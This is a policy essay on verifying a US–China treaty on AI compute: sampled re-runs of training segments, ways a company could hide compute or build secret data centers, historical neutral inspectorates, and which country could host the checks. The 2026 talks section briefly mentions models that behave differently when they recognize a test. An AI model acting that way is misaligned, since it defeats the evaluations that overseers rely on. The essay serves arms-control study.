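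Suppose that a company has 10,000 chips, each able to do 10¹⁵ operations per second, about the speed of an H100. It declares that it used them at 40 percent of that speed for 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds. The total is:

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations

This is 31 times the limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues, but some looser proposals would allow it with a license.

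The laboratory has 1,000 chips of the same kind and also runs them at 40 percent. Repeating the whole run would take it 900 days, but repeating 1 percent would take nine. If the company divides the run into 30,000 segments, each represents a little over four minutes of the full cluster's work. The laboratory needs about 43 minutes to repeat one, so it can check 300 in nine days.

If 1 percent of the segments are false, each random check has a 99 percent chance of missing them. The chance that all 300 checks miss is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent, so the laboratory finds at least one false segment about 95 percent of the time. The table shows how the chance of detection changes if the company cheats more or less.

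| False segments | Operations they could hide | Chance that 300 checks find one | Laboratory time for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 (10%) | 3.1 × 10²⁴ | Almost 100% | Less than 1 day |
| 300 (1%) | 3.1 × 10²³ | 95% | 9 days |
| 30 (0.1%) | 3.1 × 10²² | 26% | 86 days |
| 10 (0.03%) | 1.0 × 10²² | 10% | 233 days |

Sampling is therefore good at catching large violations. To hide 10²⁴ operations, the company would have to falsify about 3 percent of the segments and would have less than a one in 10,000 chance of escaping 300 checks. But a run just above the draft's monitoring threshold of 10²² would probably go unnoticed.

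A small state could afford this laboratory. At roughly $300,000 for a server with eight H100s, the chips would cost about $38 million, and they would need about a megawatt of power. Switzerland's Alps supercomputer has about ten times as many chips.

The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- The company records every segment before it learns which ones the laboratory will check.
- Nobody can predict or influence the random choice.
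- An honest segment gives the same result when the laboratory repeats it.
- A false segment always gives a different result.

Encryption and shared random numbers can satisfy the first two assumptions. Exact repetition is harder because computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the result slightly. A run split across 1,000 chips may add them in a different order from one split across 10,000. If the laboratory accepts small differences, a clever cheat can use them to avoid detection. For the last assumption, Baker and colleagues list the unsolved problem of detecting code and data designed to pass a partial re-run.

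Training is harder to check than answering users' questions. The blog post *If you can't trust then verify*, which explains a related proposal by Cankaya, points out that an answer has a clear input and output, while a training run may go on for a long time between saved states. In the post's example, the company would have to save the model's state every four minutes. For a large model, each save could take up several terabytes, and the total could be perhaps 200,000 terabytes, which is expensive but possible. The company could save less often, but the laboratory would then need longer to check each segment.

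Even a perfect re-run would not show what else the chips did. The company declared only 40 percent of their theoretical capacity. Much of the rest is normal waste, because chips often wait for data, but some could go to hidden work. A power meter would not rule that out. If the results from Kimpson and colleagues held for these chips, a schedule could hide 41 percent of the cluster's capacity from the meter. That is 3.2 × 10²⁵ operations, as many as in the declared run. Even their tightest limit, 5.9 percent, would leave room for 4.6 × 10²⁴ operations, more than four times the threshold for the ban in the treaty draft. Inspectors would need network taps or cameras to detect what the meter missed.

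The laboratory would also not detect a company that described its training honestly but later used the model for something forbidden or copied it to a secret site.

### Where to put the laboratory

A laboratory in a neutral state would need complete copies of both countries' best models, at least for the segments it checked. The most valuable part of a trained model is its weights, the numbers that make it up. A model with 500 billion weights takes up about a terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. The host's intelligence service, or a local technician working for one of the rivals, would have a strong motive to steal them. Few small states would want to be responsible for guarding both countries' models.

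Engineers can reduce the risk. The laboratory could be a sealed room that releases only a "pass" or "fail" result. It could erase the models after each check, and the owner could keep the encryption keys. If the host seized the building, both sides would lose their means of checking for a while, but neither would lose much computing power. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that, if countries made a serious effort, they could use special monitoring hardware and a "mutually verified data center" to verify compliance with rules on AI in data centers within a few years. Scher and Thiergart are less optimistic and call computing infrastructure that both sides trust "a tall order".

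These checks don't have to take place in a neutral country. *If you can't trust then verify* describes a version in which the secure room is inside the operator's own data center, so the model never leaves the building. The operator and the verifier each bring a computer and check the same segment. If they disagree, a neutral third party could run the segment on another computer and judge how serious the problem is.

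The secure room at home seems better for the rivals, because it protects the models and gives them a neutral opinion only when they need one. The neutral country would have a smaller but still useful job. Its experts would have to keep a computer ready, understand both sides' software and show that nobody had tampered with their equipment.

### Moving the big clusters to neutral soil

A more radical idea is to move the rivals' largest clusters to a neutral country and let both sides inspect them there. Neither government could then lock out the other's inspectors by closing its borders. If inspectors found a violation, the host could cut the power. A side that broke the agreement might also lose its clusters, which would give both sides a strong reason to comply.

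The best-known plan for moving chips doesn't depend on neutral countries. *AI 2040*, a detailed scenario from the AI Futures Project, an American forecasting group, recommends that the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a summary by a writer who contributed to the scenario, explains that both countries would move nearly all their chips to licensed data centers and admit each other's auditors. Other countries would be involved more as participants than as enforcers, agreeing to the rules later and getting benefits that include data centers on their territory.

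Moving AI clusters to a neutral state would give the host physical control of the models and the computing power. A thief at a neutral laboratory might copy a model during a check, but at a relocated cluster the models would be there all the time, along with the staff, the users' data and the company's daily research. Seizing the cluster would also do much more harm, because the owner would lose the machines it needs to run its AI. A host under pressure from one rival could threaten to switch off the other's cluster, so the owner would probably keep reserve computing power at home, which would then need inspectors too.

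Moving a cluster to a neutral state doesn't make its work easier to verify. Inspectors in Abu Dhabi would need the same meters, network taps and sample checks as inspectors in Texas. The move would improve their physical access, but a treaty can provide that without moving anything. In their draft treaty, Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors should be able to reach any declared cluster within 12 hours of an international airport.

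There may also be no neutral country with enough room for this design. Even the planned Abu Dhabi campus would hold only about an eighth of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips. An agreement might cover only the largest clusters, and the UAE has room for some of those, but it has already sided with the United States.

### Undeclared sites elsewhere

A rival can get around all three designs by building a secret data center somewhere else. Satellites can find big ones by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s gives off about 10 megawatts of heat and usually needs cooling towers or large water-cooled machines, which look out of place on a building that small. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which software searching satellite images found every data center above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones.

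A site with 100 H100s fits in a shipping container, and one with 1,000 can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or hotel. If a government hides its data centers, Koopmanschap and Barten think that even sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s might escape notice, though hiding 100,000 would be difficult. Their estimate relies on public research, and intelligence agencies can probably do better.

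A secret site with 1,000 H100s, running at the same 40 percent as in the example, could break the proposed ban by passing 10²⁴ operations in 29 days, and satellites would probably not detect the site. Inspectors could enforce a ceiling of 10²⁷ much more easily, because the same site would need about 80 years to reach it.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes how a government could cheat by doing forbidden experiments on a small hidden cluster, then using what it learned in a larger, apparently legal run on monitored chips at a declared site. Inspectors might notice unfamiliar methods in the larger run if they were allowed to read its code.

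According to *Introducing Plan A*, the AI Futures Project expects the two governments to find 98.5 percent of existing chips. It calculates that a secret project with the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. But 1.5 percent of 20.2 million chips is about 300,000, or 30 times the cluster in the example. The estimate also depends on training methods improving slowly. Scher and colleagues cite research finding that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, a ceiling of 10²⁴ operations would have to drop to about 4 × 10²² within three years to prevent the same abilities, and a few dozen hidden chips would be enough to exceed it.

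A neutral country can make sure that there are no secret sites on its own territory, but it can do little about those in China or the United States beyond offering whistleblowers a safe home. Baker and colleagues argue that every country with large amounts of AI computing would have to join an agreement, because a country outside it could misuse its chips or rent them to one of the parties. Malaysia and the UAE are therefore more likely to receive inspectors than to send them. The chips that Chinese companies rent in Southeast Asia would be among the first things American inspectors asked to see.

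## Whether the rivals would trust a neutral host

Most of these checks don't depend on who runs them, so a neutral host has to offer something that equipment can't, such as an arbiter both governments would believe. David Edelman, a former American official who takes part in unofficial talks with Chinese experts, says in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that the talks rest on "mutual interest" because the two governments don't trust each other. Past hosts succeeded on similar terms, with rivals using them when they needed the service and could limit the damage if the host let them down.

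### Nuclear inspectors in Vienna

Austria declared permanent neutrality in 1955, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) set up its headquarters in Vienna soon after its founding in 1957. Austria supplies the site, legal immunities and visas for staff from countries that may be enemies. The agency hires inspectors from its member states, and a country can refuse a particular inspector. Austria doesn't choose the inspectors or direct their work.

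The agency became established during the Cold War because the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to keep other countries from getting nuclear weapons. It did little to check the superpowers themselves, which verified their arms treaties with their own satellites and inspectors. The nonproliferation treaty doesn't require its five recognized nuclear powers, which include China, to accept inspections, although all five have voluntarily opened some civilian sites.

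The closest precedent for a neutral check on AI is a project that the United States, Russia and the IAEA ran from 1996 to 2002. They sought a way for inspectors to confirm that a sealed container held plutonium from a weapon without learning the weapon's design. Engineers built prototypes that measured the contents but showed only a green or red light, much as a sealed laboratory would report only whether a training run passed. The technical work went fairly well, but the two governments lost interest and the IAEA never used the system.

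The IAEA also depends on the countries it inspects, and being based in neutral Austria did not help it in Iraq or Iran. In the 1980s it missed Iraq's secret weapons program because it mainly checked what Iraq declared, even though part of the program was at the same complex as reactors it was inspecting. Iran accused the agency's director of bias and suspended cooperation in July 2025, after Israel and the United States had bombed its nuclear sites.

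### Chemical weapons inspectors in The Hague

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has worked from The Hague since 1997, although the Netherlands belongs to NATO. Its inspectors watched both Russia and the United States destroy their declared chemical weapons, which the United States finished doing in July 2023. The two countries had signed a deal in 1990 to inspect each other's stocks, but it never came into force, so the OPCW inspected them instead.

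They succeeded because both governments had already decided to give up the weapons, and the inspectors could watch from inside a known factory. No country has ever used the treaty's strongest power, which lets any member demand an inspection anywhere in another member's territory at short notice.

The United States and Russia have also both interfered with the agency. In 2002 the United States led a successful campaign to remove its first director-general, the Brazilian diplomat José Bustani, whom it accused of mismanagement. Bustani thought the real reason was his attempt to bring Iraq into the treaty, which would have complicated American plans for war. In April 2018 Dutch military intelligence caught four Russian officers with hacking equipment in a car parked next to the agency's headquarters. The host's good counterintelligence protected the agency better than neutrality alone would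 have.

### The neutral commission in Korea

The armistice that stopped the Korean War in July 1953 set up a Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission. The American-led UN Command nominated Switzerland and Sweden as members, while North Korea and China nominated Poland and Czechoslovakia, both Soviet allies. Allies could still qualify as neutral because the armistice required only that a country's forces hadn't fought in Korea.

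The commission had to check that neither side brought in extra troops or weapons, and it posted inspectors at five ports of entry in the North and five in the South. Each camp had two members and nobody could break a tie, so the commission could seldom agree on what had happened. The UN Command complained that North Korea was hiding its imports and that the Polish and Czechoslovak officers were spying in the South. The Command ended the inspections in the South in 1956. A year later it renounced the limits on new weapons, and American nuclear weapons arrived in 1958.

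The commission worked as an inspectorate for only three years, but it has lasted more than 70 as a symbol and a point of contact, and Swiss and Swedish officers are still at the border. Its voting rules mattered more than its members' reputations, and the AI treaty draft by Scher and colleagues repeats the mistake in those rules by including two vetoes.

### Crypto AG

Switzerland's worst precedent is Crypto AG, a company in the canton of Zug that sold encryption machines to more than 120 governments. Many customers trusted it partly because it was Swiss. In February 2020 The Washington Post and the broadcasters ZDF and SRF revealed that the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly bought the company in 1970 and rigged many of its machines so that they could read customers' messages. The Germans sold their share in the early 1990s, but the CIA remained an owner until 2018.

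A Swiss parliamentary inquiry found in November 2020 that the country's intelligence service had known since 1993 that foreign agencies owned the company, and that the service later benefited from the arrangement. China never bought the company's machines, apparently because it suspected Western ties. Chinese officials who distrust an inspectorate in Geneva can therefore cite a case where such suspicion was right.

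The United States and the Soviet Union handled the same problem better when they set up their hotline in 1963. Both ends used cipher machines made in Norway, a NATO member, but each government produced the keys for its own messages, used each key only once, and delivered copies through its embassy in the other capital. The Norwegian manufacturer therefore had little chance of reading the messages.

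An AI inspectorate should copy the hotline by letting each side bring its own computer to a sealed room and take the shared equipment apart. Neither side would then have to trust the country that supplied the room.

### A neutral address and a neutral inspector

A country can be a good meeting place without inspecting anything. From 1973, American and Soviet officials met regularly in Geneva to argue in private about whether each side was keeping to their missile treaties. Switzerland hosted the meetings while the two governments checked compliance themselves.

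A neutral inspector's independence seems to depend more on who pays the inspectors and who owns their equipment than on where they have their office. In the 1990s a United Nations commission inspected Iraq's weapons, but many of its inspectors were on loan from governments and used equipment from American intelligence. American newspapers reported in early 1999 that the United States had used the inspections to eavesdrop on Iraq's military. That December the UN replaced the commission with one that employed its own inspectors.

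A neutral venue doesn't guarantee useful talks. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the American government sent technical experts to the 2024 AI meeting in Geneva to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese government sent foreign policy experts who wanted export controls lifted. Ryan Hass of Brookings calls the meeting "shambolic".

### What Trump and Xi have agreed

The current talks began without a neutral host. On September 20, 2026, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents. Stanciuc reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026) that the proposal left out chip export controls. China's commerce ministry called the discussion the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold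 first dialogue on AI* (2026).

Later that week in Washington, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a continuing dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The White House calls the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue, using Trump's preferred term for AI, while Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) calls them a dialogue on artificial intelligence. Both governments said the next exchange would be in November.

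The two governments left most details of the channel open. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it isn't clear which incidents would be serious enough to report or what each side would tell the other. By mid-November the governments still hadn't said who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

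On November 10 Bessent said that the leaders' next meeting, in Shenzhen, China, would advance the dialogue. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in charge of them. China's public summary of the agreement didn't list those subjects.

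Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen for about an hour on November 19. It was their third meeting of the year, after Beijing in May and Washington in September, and they expect to meet again in Miami in December (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) claims that they agreed on basic AI safeguards. A report from a single news aggregator is weak evidence of this, especially since Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails.

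It is unclear whether officials also held a separate session in November. They had announced no date by November 17, and a week later Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next round as due that month. If the Shenzhen summit counts as the launch, the dialogue started in China after preparation in the United States. Neither government's public agenda includes verification.

The Trump administration has also ruled out some of the roles a neutral host might hope for. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, as writing that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Kratsios would almost certainly count a large international inspectorate as global governance, but perhaps not a deal between the two governments that named a Swiss arbiter.

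### Whether direct talks make a host unnecessary

The current agenda doesn't need a host. A warning that an AI model has broken into another country's power grid should arrive within minutes, and sending it through Geneva would only slow it down. American experts don't expect much more from the dialogue soon. In China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests starting with "selective sharing" of limited information about incidents, some of it already public. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggests technical exchanges, for example on how to test models that behave differently when they recognize a test.

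A third country could still help the two sides practice responding to alerts. EconoTimes cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the two governments lack a shared understanding of how to respond to an alert, so one could mistake a technical accident for an attack. Officials could rehearse such cases in Singapore or Geneva, using invented incidents and no real secrets. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* adds that neither government has the "bureaucratic scaffolding" to develop and carry out AI agreements. A host can't build that, but both governments would at least learn from regular exercises which officials they need.

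If the talks ever produced a limit on AI training, an outsider would become more useful. The United States and China would have to check data centers in countries such as Malaysia and the UAE, whose governments might object to inspectors from either rival. The two rivals might also disagree about a measurement. Mutual inspections can also stop when relations are bad. American and Russian inspectors stopped visiting each other's nuclear bases in 2020 because of the pandemic, and after invading Ukraine, Russia refused to let the visits resume. Neutral inspectors might have continued, though Iran has shown that a government can shut them out too.

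### The main objections

The most obvious objection is that the United States and China have no agreement to verify. James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, said at the event China Daily covered that arms control is not a suitable framework for AI now, because the two sides see the risks differently and lack the necessary data.

But a host can prepare before a treaty exists. In the 1970s neutral Sweden proposed that a group of scientists meet in Geneva to work out how countries could detect nuclear tests by sharing earthquake data. The group ran trials for two decades before governments finished the test ban treaty in 1996. That treaty still isn't in force, partly because the United States and China have signed but not ratified it. An organization in Vienna has nevertheless built around 300 monitoring stations, which picked up all six of North Korea's announced tests. A small state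 could start similar trials for AI with public models and rented chips. It might spend years preparing for an agreement that never comes, but the trials would be cheap.

A host can also give in to pressure or spy on its guests. Bustani's removal and Crypto AG show that these fears are realistic. The best safeguard is to give the host little to steal and no power to stop the work. An inspectorate could keep copies of its records in several countries, collect its budget years in advance and let each government hold the keys to its own data. It would still need the host to admit inspectors and protect the building.

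Great powers also usually prefer to inspect each other, as Andersson Sundén and colleagues found. This objection holds for the most secret sites, because each government would want its own experts inside the other's best laboratories, and a Swiss colleague would add little. The chemical weapons case shows only that rivals will accept international inspectors when their own deal fails and they have already agreed on the result they want.

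Edelman raises two further doubts about an IAEA for AI. International organizations may be even slower than governments, and they tend to leave out private companies, which own most AI. The second problem is easier to solve, since the OPCW already inspects private chemical plants. Slowness is harder to fix because AI companies release new models every few months, and an inspectorate whose members must vote to update a test would always be behind.

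### Other places that want the job

China has proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai as a venue, but Chinese officials don't present it as the only one. Asked in September whether the deal with Trump meant that China was changing its approach, a foreign ministry spokesman said that the UN should be the main channel and that China was also willing to talk to the United States directly (Sputnik, *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026)). In November, another spokeswoman criticized "closed and exclusive" groups when a reporter asked about an American supply-chain agreement with nine countries (曾, *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通* (2026)). The Shanghai organization could help China persuade the organization's members to accept Chinese safety tests, but it can't be a neutral inspector of China.

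The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security has the opposite problem, because neither rival's government has joined it. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that six countries and ten companies signed it on November 9. They promised to allow outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, so the call might get inspectors into some American companies without a treaty, but it offers no comparable way into Chinese ones.

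Britain wants to use its 2027 presidency of the G20, which includes both rivals, to negotiate a "Manchester Compact". Its aims include independent checks, human oversight and the disclosure of incidents, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026). This makes the British plan the most direct competitor to a neutral host. But Stan reports that the United States has asked the G20 not to govern AI, and China may see Britain as too close to Washington.

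In July, the Indian think tank Strategic Foresight Group proposed a Global Compact on Extreme AI Risks that would have no central regulator. ICT4Peace's *New Report Finds Emerging AI Safety Convergence* describes the compact as a set of minimum safeguards against AI that helps people build weapons of mass destruction or escapes human control. It also argues that countries with large markets, infrastructure or energy supplies have "substantial leverage" even if they don't develop the best models. Those countries probably do have such leverage over rules for selling AI, but much less over access to chips.

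Thomas Greminger, who runs the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, supports the compact in *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe*. He thinks a shared sense of threat may be enough to bring the rivals together, and cites cooperation on the ozone layer and nuclear proliferation. It may well lead them to negotiate, but they could do so in Shenzhen or Miami, without a neutral host.

### Scoring four possible hosts

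The past cases suggest that an acceptable host needs six things. The scores below are rough judgments, where 0 means weak, 1 mixed and 2 strong. They apply to hosting an office for records, inspectors and arbitration, not large data centers.

| Feature | Switzerland | Singapore | UAE | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable to both governments | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Able to resist pressure | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
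| Experience of sensitive hosting | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Expertise in AI | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Unlikely to spy on the office | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Likely to stay out of a US–China war | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total out of 12 | 10 | 6 | 2 | 4 |

Switzerland has no foreign bases, a free trade agreement with China since 2014, and decades of experience with UN agencies. Its universities have trained a large model and could supply technical staff. Crypto AG counts against it, and the United States has shown that it can hurt the Swiss economy. In August 2025 Trump put a 39 percent tariff on Swiss goods. Three months later he agreed to lower it to 15 percent, after Swiss companies had promised large investments in America.

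Singapore talks regularly to both governments and knows how to test AI systems. In 2015 it hosted the first meeting between the leaders of China and Taiwan since 1949, and in 2018 it hosted the summit between Trump and North Korea's Kim Jong Un. But it belongs to Pax Silica, lets American warships use its port and needs American licenses for its chips. Journalists also reported in 2013, based on documents that Edward Snowden leaked, that Singapore had helped American and Australian intelligence tap undersea cables.

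The UAE has arranged exchanges of thousands of prisoners between Russia and Ukraine, so it can work with both sides of a war. But it scores badly on trust because its AI industry has sided with the United States, its chip supply depends on American approval and it hosts a large American military base. Reuters reported in 2019 that the UAE had hired former American intelligence officers to hack foreign governments and critics.

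India would have scored much better in 1953, when both sides in Korea accepted it as chair of a commission that looked after prisoners who refused to go home. Now it has a border dispute with China and AI ambitions of its own. Its intelligence services would have strong reasons to look at China's secrets, and Chinese officials would assume they were doing so.

The totals overstate the chances of India and the UAE, because expertise can't make up for a refusal by Beijing. Even Switzerland's 2 in the first row means only that neither Washington nor Beijing has an obvious reason to say no. If the two governments wanted to spread the risk, they could keep the records in Geneva and run the technical exercises in Singapore, so that neither host would see everything.
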